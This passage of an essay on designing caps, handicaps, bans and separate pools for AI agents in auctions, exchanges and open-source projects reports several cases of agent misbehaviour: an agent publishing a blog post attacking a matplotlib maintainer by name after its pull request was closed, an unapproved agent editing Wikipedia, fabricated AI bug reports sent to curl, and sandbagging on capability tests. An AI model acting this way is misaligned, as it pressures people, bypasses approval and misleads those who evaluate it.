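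Even with a good identity check, a person can get around a cap with someone else's help. In January 2020, the fantasy sports company DraftKings changed the standings of a contest after a married couple had each entered the maximum of 150 line-ups and one of them had won $1 million. The couple denied working together. NIH could face a less visible version of the same problem if a senior scientist who has used up six applications asks a junior colleague to lead the seventh.

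An identity can also cost less than it appears to. If a rented credential costs $20 and works on ten websites, it costs $2 per website. A refundable stake costs its owner only what the money could have earned elsewhere. At 5 per cent interest, a $100 stake costs $5 a year, so it would not protect a cap that is worth $30 a year to evade.

The main weakness of RLN is that someone with ten memberships can send ten times as many messages without putting two points on the same line, so nobody can take her stakes. Gürel, Şen and Yayla (2026) propose a version in which a group shares a single message allowance and a single stake. A company could use it to put all its agents under one limit, but the cryptography can't force the company to register them as one group. Whether a person's agents should share one quota is a separate question.

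Economists who study auctions call a related problem false-name bidding. *The Effect of False-Name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2004) analyses it in the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, a generalisation of the second-price auction, where people can bid on combinations of items. The items go to the bidders with the highest combined bids, and each winner pays the value that the others lose because of its presence. Honest bidding is the best strategy if everybody has only one identity.

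Suppose Ann values a pair of advertising slots at $100, but one slot alone is worthless to her. Bob values each slot at $40. If both bid honestly, Ann wins the pair and pays $80, the value Bob would have got. But if Bob bids under two names, each offering $101 for a different slot, both names win. Without either one, the other's $101 would still have beaten Ann's $100, so neither name's presence makes another bidder worse off, and both pay nothing. Bob gets $80 of value for free, even though Ann values the pair more.

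The example also shows that *cv* can understate what an identity is worth. Bob's second identity wins a slot worth only $40 to him, but it also removes the price he would have paid for the first. If the second identity cost $50, he would still gain $30. In such an auction, the operator has to compare the cost of an identity with everything its owner gains from it, including better prices for the owner's other identities.

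Yokoo and colleagues proved that when participation is voluntary, no auction of this kind can both make false names useless and always give the items to the people who value them most. The seller can instead sell the two slots only as a pair. Bob then can't gain by splitting his bid, but the seller can't give the slots to two people who each want one.

### Heavy human users and careful agents

A cap is neutral in form because everyone has the same published allowance. It still restricts agents most, since they are the most likely to act thousands of times a day, and the designer usually knows this in advance. The ISE chose its threshold after confirming that ordinary investors placed far fewer orders, so the effect was close to that of a rule against professional traders. But nobody had to decide who was a professional, and a trader could regain the advantages by placing fewer orders.

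In Patten's terms, this is neutral treatment with unequal effects. The purpose test gives a reason to accept those effects when the cap protects something scarce, such as reviewers' time. A seventh application takes as much of that time as the first, whoever wrote it. A cap is harder to defend when it limits activity that helps everyone, such as correcting prices in a prediction market.

Some traders who exceed a threshold are human hobbyists, and intermediaries can make the consequences much worse for them. An options customer who exceeds 390 orders loses priority and pays higher fees, but the exchanges still let her trade. Moomoo's *390 Professional Orders Rule*, however, restricts such customers to closing existing positions for three months or a quarter, because the broker doesn't support professional trading. It also counts rejected and cancelled orders towards the limit.

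The history of the threshold also suggests that Buterin's advice to keep rules simple and change them rarely is hard to follow. A single number came to need definitions for how to count parts of orders, split orders and replaced orders, and each definition moved some traders across the threshold. A numerical threshold is still better than having a committee judge each trader, because outsiders can check the count. But the count is objective only while people agree on what to count, and agents can restructure their activity around any definition.

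A strong agent may never reach the limit. The agents on Anthropic's internal platform averaged roughly one action every 80 seconds. At that pace, an agent would place about 290 options orders in a trading day, well below the limit of 390, and would keep the same priority as someone who trades once a week. Volume limits can even make quality more important, because an applicant who may submit only six proposals gains more from an agent that can pick and polish the best six.

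## Handicaps and preferences

A cap on volume does little about an agent that wins with a few excellent entries. A handicap can do more because it changes how much each entry counts while keeping everyone in the same contest. Public buyers commonly use one, treating bids from preferred suppliers, such as local businesses, as lower than they are (Mummalaneni, 2026). With a 10 per cent discount, a local firm's bid of $105,000 counts as $94,500 and beats an outsider's bid of $100,000, although the buyer still pays the local firm $105,000.

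The buyer seems to lose $5,000 here but may save money over many contracts, because an outsider who knows about the discount has a reason to bid lower than usual.

### Favouring the weaker bidder

Suppose a seller offers one item to two bidders. The weak bidder's value for it is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and the strong bidder's is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 2. Each bidder knows their own value, while the seller knows only the ranges. In a second-price auction, a strong bidder with a value of 1.8 pays only 0.3 if the weak bidder's value is 0.3. The seller can prevent this with a minimum price. If the same minimum applies to both bidders, the seller earns the most by setting it at 0.75, which brings in 0.557 on average.

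Roger Myerson proved in 1981 that a seller can do better by treating the bidders differently. The seller converts each bidder's value *v* into a "virtual value" and sells to whoever has the highest one, as long as it is above zero. Lecture slides from the University of Tokyo (2025) give the formula:

*ψ*(*v*) = *v* − (1 − *F*(*v*))/*f*(*v*),

where *F*(*v*) is the chance that this bidder's value is below *v*, and *f*(*v*) is the probability density at *v*. The subtracted part reflects the profit that the seller has to leave bidders because only they know their own values.

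For the weak bidder, *F*(*v*) = *v* and *f*(*v*) = 1, so the virtual value is 2*v* − 1. For the strong bidder, *F*(*v*) = *v*/2 and *f*(*v*) = 1/2, so it is 2*v* − 2. The weak bidder therefore needs a value of at least 0.5 to win, and the strong bidder needs at least 1. If the weak bidder's value is *w* and the strong bidder's is *s*, the strong bidder wins against a qualifying rival only if 2*s* − 2 is greater than 2*w* − 1, which means

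*s* > *w* + 0.5.

The winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won, so honest bidding remains the best strategy. If *w* is 0.8 and *s* is 1.6, the strong bidder wins and pays 1.3, instead of the 0.8 it would pay in an ordinary second-price auction. If *s* is only 1.2, the weak bidder wins and pays 0.7, even though the item is worth more to the strong bidder.

| Rule | Average revenue | Weak bidder wins | Strong bidder wins | No sale | Bidder with the lower value wins |
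|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction with no minimum | 0.417 | 25% | 75% | 0% | Never |
| Minimum of 0.75 for both | 0.557 | 11% | 61% | 28% | Never |
| Minimum of 0.5 for the weak bidder and 1 for the strong | 0.625 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| The same two minimums and a handicap of 0.5 | 0.646 | 31% | 44% | 25% | 12.5% |

The full handicap raises about 16 per cent more revenue than the best single minimum price. Roughly three-quarters of that gain comes from setting a higher minimum price for the strong bidder, and the rest comes from adjusting how the two bids compare. The weak bidder's average profit rises from 0.013 to 0.073, while the strong bidder's falls from 0.372 to 0.198. In one auction in eight, the item goes to the bidder who values it less.

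A seller who cares only about money would choose this rule, so a handicap doesn't show that the operator is trying to be fair. The rule also can't be neutral in the formal sense. The slides describe the optimal mechanism as "Not anonymous or distribution-free", meaning the seller has to know which bidder is which and how much each tends to value the item.

### How large a handicap should be

*Government procurement and international trade* (McAfee and McMillan, 1989) applied Myerson's theorem to governments buying from domestic and foreign firms. A government that wants to pay as little as possible should usually favour whichever group tends to have higher costs, because this forces the lower-cost group to bid lower. In the paper's simulations, the best preference was about a third of the difference in average costs and varied little with the number of bidders, as long as there were few.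 With very many bidders, competition already keeps prices down and the best preference is zero.

With two firms in each group and domestic costs 50 per cent higher on average, the best preference reduced the government's expected payment by only 1.5 per cent, from 162.82 to 160.38. The government paid about 161 when foreign firms competed against a 10 per cent domestic preference, and 250 when it excluded them.

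A preference can be inexact without costing the government much, as long as it favours the bidders with higher costs. McAfee and McMillan found that Canada's fixed 10 per cent preference for domestic firms would cost at most 1 per cent more than the ideal one when those firms' costs were 10 to 50 per cent higher than foreign firms'. But when domestic firms' costs were 10 per cent lower, giving them a 25 per cent preference raised the government's costs by 9.6 per cent.

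Operators can also handicap bidders without calling it a handicap. Cole, Davies and Kaplan (2017) showed that a tariff on foreign firms can reproduce any price preference in the bidding, so an agreement that bans only price preferences may not end the discrimination. Similarly, an auction site that promised to count all bids equally could still handicap AI agents by charging them a higher fee when they win.

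### Contests in which losers also pay

Unsuccessful grant applicants don't get back the effort they put into their applications. Economists model such contests as all-pay auctions, in which the highest bid wins but everyone pays their own bid, whereas in most auctions the losers pay nothing.

Suppose an AI agent and a person compete for a $100 prize, which goes to the better entry. Each unit of quality costs the agent's owner $1 and the person $2.50. The person will never produce more than 40 units, because 40 units already cost as much as the prize. In equilibrium, the person enters nothing 60 per cent of the time and otherwise picks a quality at random between 0 and 40. The agent always picks at random between 0 and 40, since it never needs more than 40 to win. On average, the agent produces 20 units and the person 8.

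Now suppose the organiser caps quality at 18 units, perhaps by limiting the length of entries. The agent can no longer pull ahead, so the person has a reason to try. Both produce 18 units, and the organiser picks a winner at random. Total quality rises from 28 to 36. In a 1998 paper on lobbying, Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale similarly found that a cap on political contributions could increase the total that lobbyists spent.

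However, the cap lowers the average quality of the winning entry from 22.7 to 18. Raising the cap slightly wouldn't fix this, because the person is willing to match the agent only if the cap is below 20. A grant committee that wants the best project should therefore not use this cap, though a charity that wants many people to work on a problem might.

A handicap works much better in this example. If the organiser counts each unit of the person's quality as 2.5, the two compete as equals and both try harder.

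| Rule | Person's chance of winning | Total quality | Average quality of winning entry | Person's average profit | Agent owner's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 20% | 28 | 22.7 | $0 | $60 |
| Cap of 18 units | 50% | 36 | 18 | $5 | $32 |
| Person's quality counts 2.5 times | 50% | 70 | 46.7 | $0 | $0 |

The person wins more often under the handicap but is no better off, because the extra effort offsets the extra winnings. The organiser gets all the benefit. The model assumes that everyone knows both contestants' costs and that the organiser judges quality perfectly, neither of which is likely in a real grant round.

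### US spectrum auctions

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auctions licences to use radio frequencies. Congress required it to encourage small businesses and businesses owned by women or minorities to take part, so the FCC introduced bidding credits, which reduce the price a favoured bidder pays.

Suppose a small firm can pay at most $75 million for a licence that is worth $120 million to a large company. Without a bidding credit, the large company wins for about $75 million. With a 25 per cent credit, the small firm can bid $100 million and pay $75 million, so the large company has to bid about $100 million to win, and the government gains $25 million. But if the licence is worth only $90 million to the large company, the small firm wins at about that price and pays $67.5 million after the credit, which is $7.5 million less than the government would have received without it.

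Ayres and Cramton estimated that the credits increased the government's revenue by $45 million in an auction of paging licences in the mid-1990s, because established companies bid more aggressively. In a shorter article, they report that an autumn auction raised $15 million (5 per cent) more than a summer auction of similar licences with much smaller preferences, even after accounting for the cost of the subsidies. Demand could also have changed between the two auctions, so the comparison alone doesn't show that the credits caused the increase.

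Higher revenue didn't mean equal results. Baynes and Bush found that, even with race-based credits, minority participants in FCC auctions received fewer opportunities to own spectrum, on average, than other participants. Ayres and Cramton argued that extra revenue was not enough to make affirmative action constitutional.

By 2015 the main dispute was over who counted as a small business. The satellite television company DISH had bid in partnership with two small firms that qualified on paper for a 25 per cent discount. DISH owned 85 per cent of each, and the two firms together claimed about $3.3 billion in credits. The FCC refused the credits because it found that DISH effectively controlled both firms, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2022. ITIF (2015), a think tank that criticised the credit programme, pointed out that companies had been exploiting the programme's loopholes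 since 1996.

A bid doesn't show who controls the bidder, so the FCC had to examine the agreements between the companies. A website that favored weak agents would have the same problem if the owner of a strong agent entered through someone else's account. The strong agent's owner could also let a weak agent win and then buy the item from the weak agent's owner. McAfee and McMillan's theory assumes no such resale, and they warn that resale would undermine the optimal rule.

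### Speed bumps on stock exchanges

US exchanges have tried to handicap fast traders with delays known as speed bumps. These delays are meant to reduce latency arbitrage, the race to trade at outdated prices. Frequent batch auctions also reduce latency arbitrage, but unlike speed bumps, they replace continuous trading.

IEX delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds, so the delay by itself doesn't change which trader arrives first. Rosenbaum (2026) explains in *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* that the delay still matters because price data from other exchanges reaches IEX without passing through the 38-mile coil of optical fibre that slows orders. That data takes between 185 and 341 microseconds to travel between the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey, so IEX can often adjust the resting orders it protects before a fast trader's order gets through.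 The SEC approved IEX's first exchange in 2016.

In 2019 a rival exchange, Cboe EDGA, proposed a more direct handicap. The exchange would have delayed orders that accept a displayed price by up to four milliseconds, while letting the traders who had posted those prices change or cancel them without delay. EDGA chose the length of the delay by comparing two connections between the Chicago area and New Jersey. A microwave link takes about 4 milliseconds and an optical fibre cable about 7.75, so a trader with only the cable needs nearly four extra milliseconds to catch up.

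The SEC rejected the proposal in February 2020. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe EDGA Exchange, Inc.; Order Disapproving Proposed Rule Change* (2020) states that an exchange's rule may discriminate, but the exchange must show that the discrimination isn't unfair. EDGA had not shown that the traders accepting prices used microwave links while those posting them used cables, or how much latency arbitrage took place on its exchange. It offered charts for six securities without explaining why it chose them.

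The SEC also objected that the delay was too broad. It would have applied to every share on the exchange, including those without a related futures contract in Chicago, and slowed ordinary investors as well as arbitrageurs. Traders who posted prices could have used the four milliseconds to watch purchases on other exchanges and withdraw their offers before the next order arrived, without having to offer better prices or keep them posted longer in return.

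EDGA's rule could even have failed some of the traders it was supposed to protect. Anyone who couldn't cancel an outdated order within four milliseconds would still have had it on the exchange while faster traders withdrew theirs. EDGA replied that slower traders could buy software to cancel orders for them, but gave no evidence of how much it cost or how well it worked.

Six months later the SEC approved IEX's D-Limit order. A trader who uses it posts a public price, and IEX changes that price automatically when its formula predicts the market is about to move against the trader. According to The TRADE's *Citadel Securities loses ‘Flash Boys’ appeal*, IEX launched D-Limit in October 2020. The trading firm Citadel Securities challenged the approval, but the D.C. Circuit upheld it in *Citadel Securities LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2022). IEX had better evidence than EDGA. About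 24 per cent of trading on IEX occurred during the 0.007 per cent of the day when its formula detected a likely price change, which is hard to explain unless some firms were aiming for those moments.

IEX then designed a similar system for options, but offered the protection only to registered market makers, firms that must continuously offer to buy and sell. The SEC approved it in September 2025. Citadel Securities went to court again, arguing that the rule favoured "one sophisticated set of market participants" (Bloomberg Law, *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny*, 2026), but lost in May 2026.

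| Rule | Who is delayed | Whose orders get protection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEX's original rule | Everyone | Traders whose hidden orders IEX adjusts | Approved in 2016 |
| EDGA's proposal | Traders who accept displayed prices | Traders fast enough to cancel within four milliseconds | Refused in 2020 |
| IEX's D-Limit order | Everyone | Traders who choose this type of order | Approved in 2020, upheld in 2022 |
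| IEX's options exchange | Everyone | Registered market makers who opt in | Approved in 2025, upheld in 2026 |

### What counted as unfair discrimination

Both EDGA and IEX openly favoured some traders, so these cases depended on whether that was "unfair" under the law. EDGA failed mainly because it had not shown that its rule addressed a real problem without harming many other people. The IEX rules apply only when a formula detects a likely price change, so an ordinary investor is unlikely to be trading at that moment.

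IEX also adjusts D-Limit orders itself, so a slow trader who uses one gets the same protection as a fast trader. EDGA's rule would have helped only traders who already had fast software.

The SEC has treated duties less consistently. It criticised EDGA for giving traders an advantage without requiring anything in return, but in the options case it accepted that market makers deserved protection because they already had to post prices continuously for many options. It also noted that other exchanges protected market makers without adding new duties.

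Rosenbaum emphasized that IEX follows "predetermined, transparent, and codified rules". The formula is in IEX's rulebook, and IEX can't change it without filing a proposal with the SEC. This resembles Buterin's requirement that outsiders be able to verify how a mechanism works, though the formula is much more complicated than he would probably like.

The courts asked whether the SEC had reached a reasonable decision, so these rulings don't prove that the IEX rules are fair or effective. The Yale Journal on Regulation notes that the 2026 ruling deferred to the SEC on several points. The options exchange had not yet opened, so much of the evidence came from market makers who stood to benefit. Citadel Securities also had a commercial interest, because it handles about 30 per cent of US trading in options on shares.

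The legal tests apply to securities exchanges, not to websites in general, but they are useful for judging rules about AI agents. Suppose an online marketplace delays all agents by ten seconds because a few of them buy mispriced goods and resell them. Like EDGA's rule, the delay would affect more than its targets, including an ordinary shopper whose agent is looking for a washing machine. A rule closer to the D-Limit order would let any seller have the marketplace automatically withdraw an offer when the prices of similar goods suddenly rise.

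### Measuring an agent's capability

A handicap based on capability requires measuring each agent's capability, and an agent's owner has a reason to make the agent look weak. In the worked auction, if the strong bidder persuades the seller to classify it as weak, its minimum price falls from 1 to 0.5 and it no longer has to outbid its rival by 0.5. Its average profit rises from 0.198 to 0.479.

The seller's revenue falls to 0.521, which is less than the 0.557 from using one minimum price for both. The handicap therefore pays off only if the seller classifies the strong bidder correctly often enough. If the chance of misclassification is *m*, average revenue is

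0.646 − 0.125*m*.

The seller would earn more from the single minimum price if the misclassification rate were above about 71 per cent. An operator who wants to protect weak participants might tolerate only a lower rate, because every misclassification denies them that protection.

Testing an agent may not reveal how capable it is. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) showed that people can get language models to perform badly on selected tests while still performing normally on others. An owner can also submit a weaker model for testing and use a stronger one in the auction. Even if owners identify their models honestly, two agents built on the same model could deserve different handicaps because their tools and data may differ. The specialised forecasting systems that beat general chatbots owe some of their advantage to their tools and data.

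Treating all agents as one class avoids the test but leads to other mistakes. Suppose the seller assumes that every agent is strong, and a weak agent whose value is never above 1 enters the auction. It faces a minimum price of 1, so it almost never wins, even against a person bidding by hand.

An operator could instead calculate handicaps from past results, just as chess ratings are. This rule is behaviour-based, and the handicaps update automatically. However, an agent can deliberately lose ten auctions where it could make $10 each to get a better handicap in one where it could make $1,000. Its owner can also start again with a new account.

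### Keeping a handicap up to date

Capability measures also go out of date quickly. AI forecasters still trailed Metaculus's professionals in February 2026, so a handicap designed then to help the weaker side would have favoured the AI systems. By September, when an AI won the Metaculus Cup, that handicap could have been helping the stronger side. McAfee and McMillan's 9.6 per cent increase in costs also came from a preference that favoured the wrong side.

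Even when the stronger side stays the same, the right handicap can change a lot. If the weak bidder's value is still uniform between 0 and 1 but the strong bidder's ranges up to *a*, the revenue-maximising handicap is

(*a* − 1)/2.

The handicap is 0.5 when *a* = 2, but it rises to 1.5 if the strong bidder's range doubles to *a* = 4. The seller also has to double the strong bidder's minimum price, from 1 to 2. EDGA's four-millisecond delay similarly depended on technology, and one commenter asked the SEC whether the exchange would have to change the delay as connections improved.

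It is unclear who should make these changes. The operator knows its market but may profit from the handicap, as the seller does in Myerson's theory. AI companies know the most about their models but have an interest in how operators classify them. An independent tester would have less reason to favour anyone but would become a gatekeeper.

Frequent changes also conflict with Buterin's advice to revise mechanisms rarely, since each review gives the operator another chance to favour a particular competitor. Leaving the handicap unchanged avoids this risk, but it becomes less accurate as agents improve.

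A simple, approximate handicap may be a reasonable compromise where one side is consistently and clearly weaker and there are only a few bidders. The Canadian example suggests that a single fixed handicap can work nearly as well as a precise one. The operator could publish the handicap with an expiry date and return to equal treatment unless new evidence supports renewal. Where there are many bidders, or it is unclear which side is stronger, the possible gain is too small to justify measuring every agent.

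## Bans, approved registers and separate pools

A handicap lets agents compete but adjusts their chances. An operator who can't measure capability may instead decide whether agents can enter at all. The harshest option is to ban agents, a milder one is to admit only approved agents, and the mildest is to give agents a separate pool. All three are class-based rules. The main questions about each are whether it saves scarce human attention, whether it turns away good contributions, and whether it works on agents that don't declare themselves.

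### The matplotlib dispute

Matplotlib is a popular Python library for drawing charts. Its maintainers, many of them volunteers, review pull requests, which are changes that outsiders propose. In February 2026, an AI agent with the GitHub account crabby-rathbun submitted a pull request intended to make the library slightly faster. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that gives an agent a personality file it can edit. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the request because the task was meant for human contributors.

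The agent published a blog post that accused Shambaugh by name of gatekeeping, and linked to it under the closed request. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, quotes the accompanying comment: "Judge the code, not the coder." A further post, *Two Hours of War* (crabby-rathbun, 2026), argued that open source is supposed to be about "code quality, not contributor identity". The agent later apologised, and its anonymous operator contacted Shambaugh. Willison points out that an operator can easily prompt an agent to do this sort of thing, so the posts don't prove that the agent acted on its own.

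Whoever was behind it, the agent's argument is the usual one for strict neutrality. It works for Buterin's mined blocks because a computer can check them with very little computation. It works less well for pull requests because a person has to read them.

Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, gives two reasons for the refusal. The project requires a human in the loop for new code, to limit the burden on volunteer reviewers. The task was also a "good first issue", which maintainers set aside so that beginners can learn how the project works. Shambaugh had spent more time describing the problem and measuring the possible gain than it would have taken him to fix it. By the purpose test, the issue was meant to gain the project a contributor who might stay, and the three lines of code were a by-product. When an agent solves the issue, beginners can no longer use it to learn,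 and the project doesn't gain that contributor.

Matplotlib lost nothing from the ban in this case, because the maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines. They could have refused the code for that reason alone and avoided the quarrel over the contributor's identity. But they needed further discussion to reach that decision, and the rule is meant to save that effort.

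Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* now forbids agents to open issues, submit pull requests or post comments. People may use AI to understand existing code or to get ideas, and they are asked on a form to disclose any AI use. The guide also rules out "Solving topics that you wouldn't be able to solve yourself without AI". This is an unusual capability-aware rule because it limits each person to roughly what they could do unaided. It makes sense if reviewers want contributors who can answer their questions, but nobody can tell from the code whether a contributor followed it.

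Other projects set different limits. NumPy's *AI Policy* bars agents from submitting code on their own but lets a person submit generated code after checking it. silx's *Policy on generative AI* also bans using AI for easy issues, because their value is "for a human to learn by doing". webpack's *Ai Policy* allows any tool as long as a human has read the result before asking anyone else to read it.

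A contributor to *Rethinking the AI-Tool Use Policy for the agentic era*, a discussion on the forum of the software company Modular, doubts that a human in the loop helps much. He argues that the maintainer would have to review a feature whether he spent an hour writing it by hand or five minutes checking an AI's version. That is true of a single pull request, but the hour of writing also limited how many he would send, while a five-minute check barely limits them.

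None of these bans is easy to enforce. Shambaugh knew from the agent's own website that he was dealing with an agent. If its operator had posted the same three lines from an ordinary account, Shambaugh would have had little evidence of this. The ban therefore mostly catches agents whose owners don't bother to hide them.

### curl: from a bounty to a closed door

The maintainers of curl tried and failed to keep out AI-written security reports, then found that they needed them. curl is a program and code library for transferring data. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *The pressure* that it has perhaps 30 billion installations. From April 2019, the project paid bounties for security flaws reported through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes. The bounties led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost over $100,000.

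In earlier years, more than 15 per cent of the reports were real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5 per cent, while the number of reports more than doubled. Many came from language models, and some were entirely made up. In his slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg analyses one that described a nonexistent function and a crash that never happened.

According to LWN, a news site that covers open-source software, the maintainers first tried to sort reporters by asking them on a form whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting that they had. Banning offenders failed because they could open a new account the next day. Ridiculing them in public helped a little.

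At the end of January 2026, the project adopted a uniform rule and stopped paying anyone for reports. Stenberg had considered charging a fee for each report instead, but he thought international payments and refunds would create more work and the fee would deter some people with genuine findings. The project also took reports through GitHub for a month, then returned to HackerOne in March without resuming payments.

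| Period | Payment | Number of reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Bounty | Less than half the 2025 rate | Over 15% |
| 2025 | Bounty | More than double previous years | Under 5% |
| March and April 2026 | None | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

The figures for 2026 come from Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), which adds that almost every report now involves AI. When someone asked what curl had done differently to get better reports, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Ending the bounty may still have driven away people who were guessing, but the money can't be the whole explanation, because HackerOne found that other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, had seen no comparable rise in reports during the worst period.

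Better reports didn't reduce the workload. Of every 100 reports that curl received in 2025, fewer than 5 were vulnerabilities. At twice the volume and a confirmed rate of 15.5 per cent, the maintainers receive 200 reports in the same time, of which 31 are vulnerabilities and 169 are not. They therefore have over six times as many vulnerabilities to fix and nearly 80 per cent more of the other reports to read. Many of these other reports describe ordinary bugs, which are worth knowing about, but each report takes hours or days to assess, and the good ones take longer than the bad ones did.

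A ban on AI would now shut out nearly every report. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg tells people who want him to refuse AI-assisted reports on principle that a flaw is just as dangerous to users when an AI found it, and that leaving it unfixed would betray them. Attackers can also run the same tools. Even during the worst period, a ban would have blocked useful reports. Tsai, in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, quotes a Swedish news story saying that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes.

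The curl project has since restricted vulnerability reports regardless of who or what wrote them. It accepted none from 1 July until 3 August, as Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). Afterwards, in *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he called this "possibly our best project decision in a long while". The risk was that a report of a serious flaw would be delayed by a month, but curl had not published a high-severity vulnerability since October 2023.

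A break of this kind doesn't stop the reports from returning. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg described the maintainers as overloaded and announced that from 26 October people should report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly. More than 90 per cent of submissions in recent years fell below high severity. Outsiders can now help assess these reports, but attackers can read about the flaws before anyone has fixed them.

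curl has also begun to invite particular AI systems in. Stenberg asked AISLE, an AI security company that had been sending accurate reports since late 2025, to review the whole codebase. According to AISLE (2026), maintainers accepted 28 of the 29 findings that it submitted in August, and its system accounted for 18 of the 24 vulnerabilities fixed in the October release. The company is advertising its product, but the count rests on flaws that curl's own maintainers confirmed.

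In November Anthropic's scanning service sent curl, which had joined voluntarily, 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email and rated 44 of them low-severity. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg guesses that other people would otherwise have found these flaws and reported them separately. One batch from a known source may therefore save work, because people running similar tools tend to send duplicates. But the arrangement favours suppliers with a track record, and a newcomer with an equally good system has to join the queue.

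### Wikipedia's approved bots

Wikipedia's volunteers have run a formal version of this arrangement for about two decades. The English-language site lets software edit on a large scale only after named people have approved it. Its bot policy works roughly like this:

1. The operator creates a separate account for the bot and files a public request that describes the task, the program and the expected number and speed of edits.
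2. Members of the Bot Approvals Group, volunteers whom other editors appoint after a public discussion, question the operator. Anyone else may join in. The operator has to show that the task is useful and that editors want it done.
3. A member of the group authorises a short trial, usually limited to a certain number of edits or days.
4. Reviewers inspect the trial edits, and a member of the group approves the task, refuses it or asks for another trial.
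5. A senior volunteer called a bureaucrat gives the account a bot flag. The flag hides the bot's edits from the default list of recent changes, so people who patrol that list can concentrate on everyone else.
6. The bot edits at an agreed speed. The policy suggests about one edit every ten seconds for ordinary tasks and one every five seconds for urgent ones.
7. Any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions or goes beyond its approved task, and the group can withdraw its approval.

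The system saves a great deal of attention, because reviewers judge a task once instead of judging every edit. This depends on the trial predicting what the bot will do later. If a bot makes a mistake in a share *e* of its edits, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that a trial of *n* edits contains none is

(1 − *e*)^*n*.

A bot that gets 1 edit in 100 wrong has about a 60 per cent chance of completing 50 trial edits without a mistake. At one edit every ten seconds, it could then make 8,640 edits a day, about 86 of them wrong. Wikipedia can tolerate this because a simple bot's mistakes tend to be similar. Once someone notices the pattern, an administrator can stop the bot and its operator can undo the damage.

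The regime depends on gatekeepers who use their judgement, but outsiders can read the requests, objections and decisions, which makes it closer to credible neutrality than a private committee would be. Operators also have a reason to declare their bots, since an approved bot can work fast without alarming anyone. The policy also has a behaviour-based rule for cases where nobody knows whether an editor is using software. Anyone who makes rapid, careless edits on a large scale has to stop either way.

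In March 2026 Wikipedia editors had to decide what to do about an AI agent called TomWikiAssist, which had written several articles, including ones on Constitutional AI and scalable oversight, according to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. ForkLog reports that the account immediately admitted to being an AI when a volunteer asked about it. Another editor, Ilyas Lebleu, then blocked it as an unapproved bot. The agent complained on its blog, much as crabby-rathbun had, but according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles*, it accepted the block as fair and objected mainly to how it was done.

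The agent's operator could have applied for approval, but the register suits narrow programs better than general agents. Reviewers can define and test a task like repairing dead links. "Choose a subject and write about it" is much harder to test, because 50 good edits on one subject are weak evidence that an article on another will be good, and the operator can switch models after the trial. Reviewers would have to check every article, which approval is supposed to make unnecessary.

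Later that month Wikipedia editors voted 40 to 2, by IBTimes UK's count, to adopt a broader rule. It forbids using language models to generate or rewrite article content, though editors may still ask them for copyedits to their own writing. The stated reason, quoted by Gizmodo, is that text from these models "often violates several of Wikipedia's core content policies". The rule is a ban on a tool, because it applies to people as well as agents. In Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, Lebleu, who proposed the rule, says agents make the problem worse because one "can just run wild 24 hours per day".

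The rule almost certainly rejects some accurate articles. Wikipedia's volunteers evidently accept this, because checking whether each source supports each sentence can take far longer than generating the text. But enforcement is limited. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the rule names no penalties and tells editors not to identify AI text by style alone, but to consider whether it meets the site's standards and to look at the contributor's history. So when authors don't disclose that a text is AI-generated, Wikipedia has to judge the contribution itself. ForkLog quotes a remark that the site was lucky with TomWikiAssist, because other agents' operators would rather stay hidden.

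### Separate pools

Lichess, a free chess website, allows chess programs to play but keeps them separate from human players. Programs have been far stronger than any human for years, so humans are clearly the side that needs protection. Since 2018, a program's owner has been able to convert an account into a bot account, which shows the title BOT beside its name. The account must not have played any games, and the change is permanent. Bots can play people who challenge them, but they can't join the automatic pairing queue or ordinary tournaments. Lichess treats secretly using a chess program on a normal account as cheating.

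Separation protects the meaning of a human rating. In the standard Elo system, a player rated *D* points below her opponent can expect to score, per game,

1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)).

A human player can expect to win about one game in a hundred against a program rated 800 points higher. Pairing by rating would eventually keep strong programs away from most people, even if programs weren't labeled. But the best human players would still face them constantly, and every new program would beat a series of weaker players as its rating rose.

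Chess loses very little by separating people from programs. People can still practise against bots, and some choose Maia, a program trained to play like a human of a given strength. Nobody outside the game needs the best possible move. Separation would lose more in a prediction market, because the price in a people-only market would not reflect what the agents know, at least until arbitrage with the agents' market brought the two prices together.

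Lichess can also enforce its rule better than most sites could, because it can compare a suspect's moves with those of a strong chess program. A weak player who keeps finding the program's moves stands out, though someone who asks for help once in a game is harder to catch. A grant programme has no comparable benchmark, since excellent applications don't all resemble what one model would have written.

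Bug-bounty rankings have a similar problem, but the boundary is less obvious. In June 2025, an AI system built by the company XBOW reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking. XBOW said the system had submitted nearly 1,060 reports, which company staff reviewed beforehand to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. HackerOne reportedly later began ranking companies and other groups separately from individuals.

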